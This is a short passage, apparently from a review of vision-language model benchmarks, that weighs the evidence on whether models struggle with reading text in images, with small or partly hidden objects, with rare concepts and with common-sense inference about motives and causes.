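The evidence that models have trouble reading is weaker. For current models, it comes from tests that used model failures to select questions, including HumanSightBench, and even in those tests the results depend on the kind of reading. In WorldBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on documents than on any other domain.

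Only the adversarial collections provide evidence that models struggle with small or partly hidden objects, rare concepts and outside knowledge. None of these newer tests separately measures how models handle such objects or rare concepts, and HumanSightBench and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* deliberately exclude specialist knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* does give some support for the weakness AVQA calls "common sense", since models often failed to infer motives and hidden causes that people readily understood.
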